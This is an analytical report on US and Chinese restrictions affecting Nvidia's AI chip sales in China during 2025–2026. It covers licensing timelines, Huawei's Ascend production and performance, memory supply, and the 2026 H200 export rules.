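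The B30A was less powerful than the B300, but this would have done little to restrain a large buyer, who could have bought two B30As for the price of one B300 and got about the same computing power. The main drawbacks would have been the extra space and networking, and the work of dividing models among more chips. In August, Kress had called for the government to approve Blackwell chips for China, using the same arguments about American leadership as for the H20. The case was arguably stronger for the B30A, because Chinese customers would have been much more eager to buy it, but so was the objection that it would help Chinese developers catch up. In November 2025, the US government refused to allow the sale.

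### What Nvidia could sell in each month of 2025

Throughout 2025, Nvidia could sell the L20, the L2, the RTX 4090D gaming card and older chips such as the V100 to ordinary commercial customers in China without a license. It needed licenses for the H100, H200 and B200 all year, and BIS would normally refuse them. The status of its other products changed as follows.

| Month | H20 | Other changes |
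|---|---|---|
| January | No license needed | The US publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due in May |
| February | No license needed | None |
| March | No license needed | None |
| April | License needed from April 9 | The requirement also covers chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth |
| May | License needed; no approvals | The US abandons the AI Diffusion Rule |
| June | License needed; no approvals | None |
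| July | License needed; reviews begin late in the month | The US promises to grant licenses |
| August | Legal for selected customers with licenses | The US announces the 15% agreement |
| September | Legal for selected customers with licenses | Nvidia can offer the RTX Pro 6000D without a license |
| October | Legal for selected customers with licenses | The US considers the B30A |
| November | Legal for selected customers with licenses | The US refuses the B30A |
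| December | Legal for selected customers with licenses | Trump announces on December 8 that the US will allow H200 sales |

BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) dates the new review policy to January 13, 2026, and Nvidia received its first H200 license in February, so the H200 was not yet legal to ship in December despite that month's announcement.

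Nvidia could sell the H20 freely for about the first 14 weeks of 2025. For roughly the next four months it had no licenses, and for the rest of the year it could sell only to approved customers. The 64% share that IDC reports for Nvidia in the first half of 2025 therefore includes nearly three months in which Nvidia could not ship the H20, its best product for China.

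## China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips in 2025

When the US government granted the first H20 licenses in August 2025, Chinese regulators were already advising companies not to buy the chip. Over the next three months they reportedly told large technology firms to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which needed no US license, inspected chip shipments at ports, and barred foreign AI chips from data centers built with state money.

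The Chinese government published very little about its restrictions on Nvidia chips in 2025. It announced that it had summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and, in September, that it had made a preliminary antitrust finding against the company. The evidence for everything else comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from Nvidia.

Nvidia's account is the strongest evidence that unpublished restrictions existed. In its quarterly report of November 19, 2025, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using our data center products", including the chips it designed to comply with US rules. Nvidia deals directly with these customers and could be sued for misleading investors. But the report does not date the restrictions or name the agencies behind them.

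Nvidia also said it could not make a competitive data-center product for China that "receives approval from both the [US government] and the Chinese government". Elsewhere in the same report, Nvidia said US export controls had already shut it out. It was lobbying Washington to loosen those controls, so it had a reason to emphasize them.

### The summons over the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the summons the same day in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

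In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement did not describe any specific flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

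The Chips Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have required location checks on controlled chips to catch smugglers. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring the idea a week before the summons. China's Ministry of State Security had also warned on July 21 that foreign chips might contain backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive positions use domestic chips.

The summons had little legal force and did not forbid anyone to buy an H20. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and the relevant provisions capped fines for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

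The greater worry for customers ordering H20s in August 2025 was that Nvidia could face the same treatment as Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The CAC opened a formal cybersecurity review of Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it.

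### Advice against buying the H20

News organizations agreed that regulators were discouraging H20 purchases in August, but differed on how far the regulators had gone. *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters article in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the CAC and other agencies had called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies and asked why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers. Reuters' sources said officials had not ordered the companies to stop buying.

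Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. The technology news site The Information reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all Nvidia purchases. Reuters could not immediately confirm The Information's report.

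The Financial Times later reported two notices, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC told the biggest technology companies to stop new H20 orders until the government finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

These reports could all be accurate, since agencies may have given different instructions to different companies, or the same agency may have become stricter over a few weeks. A company that the CAC could fine heavily may also have seen little difference between advice and an order. Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reports H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter ending October 26, so the advice seems to have worked, though it was not the only obstacle to sales.

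### Orders for the RTX Pro 6000D

The RTX Pro 6000D shows China's role more clearly because Nvidia could sell it without US government approval. In the week of September 15, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Several of them had indicated they would buy tens of thousands.

This is the best supported of the unpublished measures. The Financial Times reported it, citing three sources, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) confirmed it with its own sources. Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the decision "isn't public".

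It is less certain whether the instruction covered anything else. The Financial Times first wrote that it applied to "all" Nvidia AI chips but then removed the word, according to Bloomberg's correction to its own summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). A month later, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* again described the September instruction as covering all Nvidia products. IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with a complete and lasting halt.

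On September 15, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. In its view, Nvidia had unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US export controls. The finding did not stop any sales, but Nvidia warned that it could lead to fines or restrictions on its networking business.

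### Customs checks

By October, China had customs teams strictly checking chip shipments at major ports, according to the Financial Times. Its three sources said the checks were first meant to ensure that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D. One said the checks had since expanded to all advanced chips, partly to catch smugglers. Two said some officials were also looking for false declarations on past imports.

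Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties. The Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's top chips entered China illegally in the three months from May 2025. If the wider checks worked, China was helping to enforce the US controls by stopping chips that American law barred from the country.

The evidence for the checks is weaker than the evidence for the RTX Pro 6000D instruction because it comes from one newspaper. Chinese customs did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports*.

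### Data centers with state funding

The last of the 2025 measures was potentially the broadest. On November 5, Reuters reported that new data centers with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel planned purchases, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Free Malaysia Today published the full article as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

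Most Chinese data centers have received some state money for construction, and Reuters counted over $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021. The rule could therefore apply to many private companies. One private company had state funding for a data center in a northwestern province and planned to equip it with Nvidia chips. It suspended the project before breaking ground, according to one source.

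But Reuters had only two sources, neither of whom identified the agency behind the order, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade policies, uses the word "reportedly" for this ban and the other Chinese chip restrictions it lists. The headline of *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* states that China "banned GPUs and TPUs from U.S. manufacturers" (TPUs are Google's accelerators), which greatly overstates what Reuters found. The reported ban did not cover data centers that companies were building entirely with their own money.

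### Incentives to buy Chinese chips

Chinese governments also made domestic chips more attractive. These chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports energy subsidies of up to 50% for companies that buy them. If a Chinese chip uses twice as much electricity as Nvidia's, a 50% subsidy makes the power bills equal.

Local governments were large customers. The central government launched a new wave of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), and provinces sped up construction of computing centers, many of them under the "implicit directives" to buy Chinese chips. Because the directives were implicit, foreign suppliers had no published rule to challenge. Local governments also issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's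 cost of renting computing power. The vouchers favor Chinese chips if they are valid only at data centers that use those chips.

A Chinese agency also announced an action plan endorsing energy-efficiency standards for the accelerators in new and renovated data centers. The standards are based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would do very badly on the second metric because it can perform only 37 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 290 for the H100.

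A strict Chinese minimum could exclude the chip because Nvidia had cut its computing speed to comply with US export controls. Nvidia warned investors that, depending on how China applied the plan, it might be unable to design a compliant product.

It is hard to say how much these incentives changed what companies bought. By IDC's count, Chinese brands' share of cards had risen from about 14% in 2023 to about 35% in the first half of 2025, before the CAC acted against the H20. Subsidies and procurement preferences may have contributed, but so may better Chinese chips and US limits on Nvidia's chips.

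### Beijing's motives

The main evidence for retaliation is the Financial Times report on the August notices. The newspaper reported that Chinese officials had stepped up their efforts after finding remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, "insulting". Lutnick had told CNBC in July that the US was selling China only its fourth-best chip, and that it wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

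Retaliation fits the timing of the summer restrictions better than that of the autumn ones. The data center ban emerged during a pause in the trade dispute, days after President Trump met Xi Jinping. Beijing may instead have been bargaining for better chips, as Trump had just said that China could deal with Nvidia, but not for the most advanced products. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* suggests that China's apparent willingness to do without American hardware could be a bluff, though it cites no official who said so.

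Lutnick's remarks also gave Beijing a practical reason to avoid the H20. He had described a policy of staying one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying American chips. The US had cut off the H20 without notice in April and reversed itself three months later, and it could cut off supply again. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of US control over its supply of high-end chips. The same concern would apply to the RTX Pro 6000D, which the US could have restricted with another letter.

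China wanted its own chip industry long before the US controls. It set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, called for greater self-sufficiency in chips. Those policies explain why Beijing would favor domestic suppliers, but not why it waited until 2025 to steer companies away from Nvidia.

A plausible reason for the delay is that senior officials had concluded, according to the Financial Times, that Chinese chips now performed comparably to Nvidia's China-specific ones. China was also aiming to triple its output of advanced chips in 2026, and the restrictions would help ensure demand for them. But the policy had drawbacks, as DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

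The Chinese government publicly cited security as its reason. The most concrete concern was about data. To get a US license, Nvidia asked its Chinese customers for documents that the US government would review, and one of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials worried these could contain client information. Tracking features were also plausible, and Nvidia told investors that government requirements for them could create vulnerabilities.

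But nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Security concerns do not easily explain why officials asked commercial companies about Chinese suppliers, or why they told them to cancel orders for a different chip. Industrial policy, which the April cutoff made more urgent, seems to best explain the measures as a whole. Lutnick's remarks probably affected their timing, and the security allegations gave regulators legal grounds to start.

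### Which shipments the measures could have affected

China's measures against Nvidia cannot explain any of the company's losses in the first half of 2025. Fortune reported that Nvidia's H20 sales to China had already fallen to zero in the quarter that ended on July 27, four days before the CAC summoned the company.

| Measure | Approximate start | Nvidia shipments it could have reduced |
|---|---|---|
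| Summons and advice against the H20 | Late July to August 2025 | H20s with US licenses, from August |
| Instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D | Mid-September 2025 | That card and possibly others, from mid-September |
| Customs checks | September or October 2025 | Legal and smuggled imports, mostly in the last quarter |
| Ban in state-funded data centers | October or November 2025 | A few in late 2025, many more in 2026 |

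The H20 was probably Nvidia's largest loss in the second half of the year. Nvidia had said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October, or roughly 160,000 to 400,000 chips at about $12,300 each. IDC's figures imply about 990,000 Nvidia cards of all kinds for the whole half-year. US licensing delays and Chinese competitors, rather than Beijing, may account for some of the missing H20s. The canceled RTX Pro 6000D orders add perhaps tens of thousands of chips to the loss.

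Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier. This was the first full half-year with all these measures in place, if they remained in force. Beijing also restricted other Nvidia products during those six months. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* reported that it asked some companies in January to halt orders for the H200. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reported that in May it stopped granting import permits for that gaming card, which Chinese AI companies had been buying as a substitute.

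## What Chinese chipmakers could supply

Beijing could steer customers away from Nvidia only if they had other chips to buy. The table below breaks down the 1.65 million cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, using IDC figures reported by Khaleej Times. The last four rows are calculated from percentages.

| Vendor | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese cards |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 49% |
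| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 7% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 5% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 140,000 | 9% |

Alibaba and Baidu are developing chips to replace Nvidia's in their own data centers, according to TrendForce, so they are probably the main customers of T-Head and Kunlunxin. Nvidia would find that business hard to win back, because its former customers now supply their own chips. Cambricon sells to other technology companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Cambricon's chip as especially popular with ByteDance.

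Huawei supplies chips to AI developers and keeps some for its own data centers. It probably also sold many to local-government computing centers that were under pressure to buy Chinese chips. Those centers are also likely customers for Hygon and the startups MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX.

### Huawei's chips compared with the H20 and H100

Patel and colleagues estimate that 81% of the Ascend accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 were 910Cs, its best model that year, and that most of the rest were older 910Bs. Two versions of a new chip, the 950PR and 950DT, followed in 2026.

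| Chip | Total processing performance | Speed relative to H100 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | about 6,000 | about 0.38 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

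*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the source for the 910C's speed. The 910C's memory figures and those for the 950 come from a report on Huawei's plans by the research group Epoch AI. The 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two, so the 910B's speed and memory bandwidth in the table are assumed to be half the 910C's.

On paper, the 910C is five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but has 20% less memory bandwidth. For a model with 60 gigabytes of parameters, the 910C could generate at most 53 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 67 on the H20. It would be far better than the H20 for training or for processing long prompts. Every Ascend in the table is above the US limit of 4,800, so Nvidia would have needed a license to sell a chip as fast as any of them to Chinese data centers.

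In practice the 910C does less well. DeepSeek's researchers put its performance at 60% of the H100's, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Institute for Progress gives the same figure. Weaker software is one likely reason. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which AI companies have spent years testing and improving. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

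Software can affect performance more than the differences in the table. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis measured one Nvidia system producing 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

Huawei has since open-sourced much of CANN and designed the 950 to support the programming style that CUDA uses. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But Epoch AI reports that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

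### Linking more chips, and the power it takes

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell chip's speed. With more than five times as many chips, the Huawei system has nearly twice the computing speed of Nvidia's, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory.

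It also uses 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. Part of the reason is that fast copper connections work only over short distances, so Huawei needs optical links between racks, with 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals to light and back. Customers have to pay for the extra electricity, but Patel and colleagues consider the power demand a manageable problem in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains.

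Chinese companies could not legally buy a GB200 system without a license, so the H20 is the more relevant comparison. An H20 can send 450 gigabytes per second to other chips, but usually only to the seven others in its server. A 910C in a CloudMatrix can send about 400 gigabytes per second to any of the 383 others in the system. Being able to reach more chips at this speed can benefit large models that run across many of them.

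Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips, too many to give every pair a full-speed connection. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and traffic between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

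### US limits on Chinese production

The US restricts three things Chinese chip designers need: equipment for plants in China, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and access to foundries abroad, which make chips to other companies' designs.

The equipment controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 24 types of equipment and three types of software and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US jurisdiction to some foreign-made tools because of the chips inside them. BIS presumes that any chip was made using American equipment, so one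 chip can be enough to bring such a tool under the rule.

The rule exempts tools from several countries with their own export controls. Patel and colleagues argue that this was a serious weakness, because Japan and the Netherlands often matched US controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the delays to stockpile equipment.

The controls have limited the quality of Chinese chips more than the number that China's plants can make. SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. More of SMIC's chips also have defects. A single defect can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies the size of those in Huawei's 910C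 (665 square millimeters) would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of those in its newer 950 (400 square millimeters). This is probably why Huawei made the newer chip smaller, and therefore slower.

The December 2024 rule's limits on HBM also cover memory made abroad, as Thompson Hine explains. BIS announced the rule on December 2, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31. Patel and colleagues say Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month. They put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

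More HBM arrived afterward. Patel and colleagues allege that a Taiwanese design company exploited the export-control exemption for HBM already attached to a permitted chip. They say it shipped Samsung memory attached to cheap processors with solder weak enough for buyers to remove the memory easily. They believe these shipments stopped after they publicized the practice, though other smuggling may have continued.

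The third restriction followed a major evasion of the controls, in which Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by ordering roughly $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which its 2023 instructions to foundries did not cover, could exceed the performance limits. In addition, it found that a customer could combine several less powerful dies into a restricted product after they left the foundry.

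The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries, from January 31, 2025, to treat any chip made with an advanced process as a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The presumption does not apply to chips from designers on an approved list, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Companies headquartered in China cannot join the list, but they can still have less powerful chips made abroad if, for example, an approved packaging company confirms how many transistors the finished product contains. In November 2026, the bureau narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

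### Where Huawei's 2025 chips came from

Early estimates of Huawei's output were much lower than IDC's 812,000. McGuire reports that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but in its September article the firm estimated 805,000 for 2025 and gave a similar range to McGuire's only for 2026. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025.

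These higher estimates are close to IDC's, though the firms may have relied on some of the same information. The Commerce Department's figure may still have been reasonable if it counted only chips with dies made in China. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others had found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they examined.

TSMC's dies could have been enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put the 2025 total at 653,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and about 152,000 other chips, presumably 910Bs with one die each. Those chips needed roughly 1.5 million dies. The 507,000 chips shipped in 2024 were mostly 910Bs and needed between 0.5 million and 0.8 million. If 20% of dies were lost in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies for both years, less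 than the 2.9 million it had obtained from TSMC. SMIC also made Ascend dies in this period, so some of TSMC's dies were probably left over.

Huawei's gains in 2025 therefore depended heavily on foreign parts that the controls had failed to stop or had stopped too late. If Huawei had shipped half as many cards and no other supplier had replaced them, Nvidia's unit share would have been about 61% instead of 55%.

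In 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei's AI chip production more than the supply of dies did. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the HBM to finish them all. They calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. McGuire is less confident in SMIC and points out that the 950 is slower than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC struggles to make good AI chips in large numbers.

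### From cards to computing power

A common way to compare computing power instead of cards is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's, as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The result depends on which models each company sold. IDC's published figures do not reveal the mix, so this example assumes one:

- Huawei's 812,000 cards were 81% 910Cs and 19% 910Bs, as SemiAnalysis estimated.
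- Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were 380,000 H20s, roughly the number it could have sold before the April 2025 license requirement, and 1.82 million L20s, standing in for its cheaper cards.

Huawei's cards then come to 659,000 × 0.76 + 153,000 × 0.38, or about 559,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's come to 380,000 × 0.15 + 1.82 million × 0.12, or about 276,000. The same mix of cards gives each company's total memory bandwidth. The shares below are of the two companies' combined totals.

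| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 812,000 | 2.2 million | 27% | 73% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 559,000 | 276,000 | 67% | 33% |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 43% | 57% |

Nvidia sold nearly three times as many cards as Huawei but provided only about half as much computing power. It kept a lead in memory bandwidth, which matters more than computing power for generating answers.

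The main result depends little on how many H20s Nvidia sold. Even if all 2.2 million of its cards had been H20s, Nvidia would have provided only 37% of the computing power, because US limits kept the best data-center chip it could sell without a license at 0.15 of an H100. Huawei would also stay ahead if the 910C's score were lowered to 0.60, to match DeepSeek's tests, and the 910B's were lowered in proportion. Smuggled chips could make a bigger difference if IDC counts them. About 320,000 of Nvidia's cards, or 15%, would have to have been H100s for it to match Huawei's computing power.

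If cards from AMD and from Chinese vendors other than Huawei were as fast as the H20 on average, Nvidia would have 28% of the computing power sold in China in 2025 and Huawei 57%. Bernstein, which estimates about 40% for each company, must have measured something else or assumed that Nvidia sold more powerful cards.

### Output in 2026

Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, or about 560,000 cards, according to IDC. That was more than two-thirds of its total for all of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in all of 2026, based on the memory available for each model.

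| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The estimates of smuggled memory are especially uncertain. Epoch AI infers them partly from unusual rises in the revenue of two companies that it suspects of supplying the memory.

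SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it. The chip is meant for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less. It would generate answers slowly, at no more than 27 tokens per second for the 60-gigabyte model, but operators can use the 950DT for that.

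Huawei's output is growing more slowly in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, almost 60% more than the estimate above for 2025, while the number of chips rises by about 85%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

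Foreign HBM still goes into about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, but Huawei has to share CXMT's HBM with other chip designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than it is making in 2026 with HBM from all sources. Chips with slower memory would add to that total.

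Huawei seems to have no trouble finding buyers. In September 2026 it put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That month it also presented a faster schedule for its next chips (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings and estimate how much computing equipment they could support. They then worked out which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They conclude that the site has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

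Horinger has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

The gap between single sites also depends on how widely each country spreads its chips, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs available by August 2026. But a site of this size already needs about 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expects the total to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, when another building is completed, and 141,000 in early 2028, when a further building with Ascend 950s is added. Horinger would then have about an eighth of Colossus 2's current computing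 power.

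## The H200 licenses and the end of shipments in 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, and the US government would take a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Trump had met Xi Jinping that autumn, and Huang had been lobbying for the change for months, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies had good reason to want the H200, because Huawei's 910C is rated at about three-quarters of its computing speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, and is harder to program.

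The January 2026 rule put the announcement into effect by moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### The performance limits

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) places these limits roughly at the level of the two chips the rule names, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limits are much closer to the MI325X than to the H200.

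| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review policy for China from January 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | about 3,400 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is about 25% below both limits. AMD's MI325X is less than 1% below the first and 8% below the second, so BIS probably set the limits by rounding up the MI325X's specifications.

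Nvidia could no longer respond to new limits by designing chips that fell just below them, as it had in 2022 and 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security now required a chip to have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. It also capped exports of each product at half of what US customers had received, so a chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero.

Nvidia's main Blackwell chips remain under the presumption of denial. The B200 exceeds the total processing performance (TPP) limit by about 71%, and even the half-size B30A would have exceeded it by at least a third.

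The H200 was the best accelerator Nvidia had been able to legally offer Chinese customers since the controls began. It has the same computing speed as the H800, with faster memory and full-speed NVLink. Compared with the H20, it is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic and has 20% more memory bandwidth. For a model with 60 gigabytes of parameters, it can generate up to 80 tokens per second for a single user, compared with up to 67 for the H20.

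### What a license requires

The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips for US customers. The volume cap limits the computing power exported to China and Macau relative to the amount shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch. For a single model such as the H200, it allows one chip for China for every two shipped for US use. The cap therefore rises only if US customers buy more H200s, and the largest were already moving to newer chips.

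An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms the chips' computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, though it can test a sample instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale.

These tests also let the US government collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still reviews applications to ship it directly from there to China with a presumption of denial. The chips have to enter the United States first, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them when they do.

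Routing the chips through the United States also helped the government avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had cast doubt on the 15% payment planned for H20 sales in 2025. A tariff is formally a tax on imports, even if the importer plans to re-export the goods immediately.

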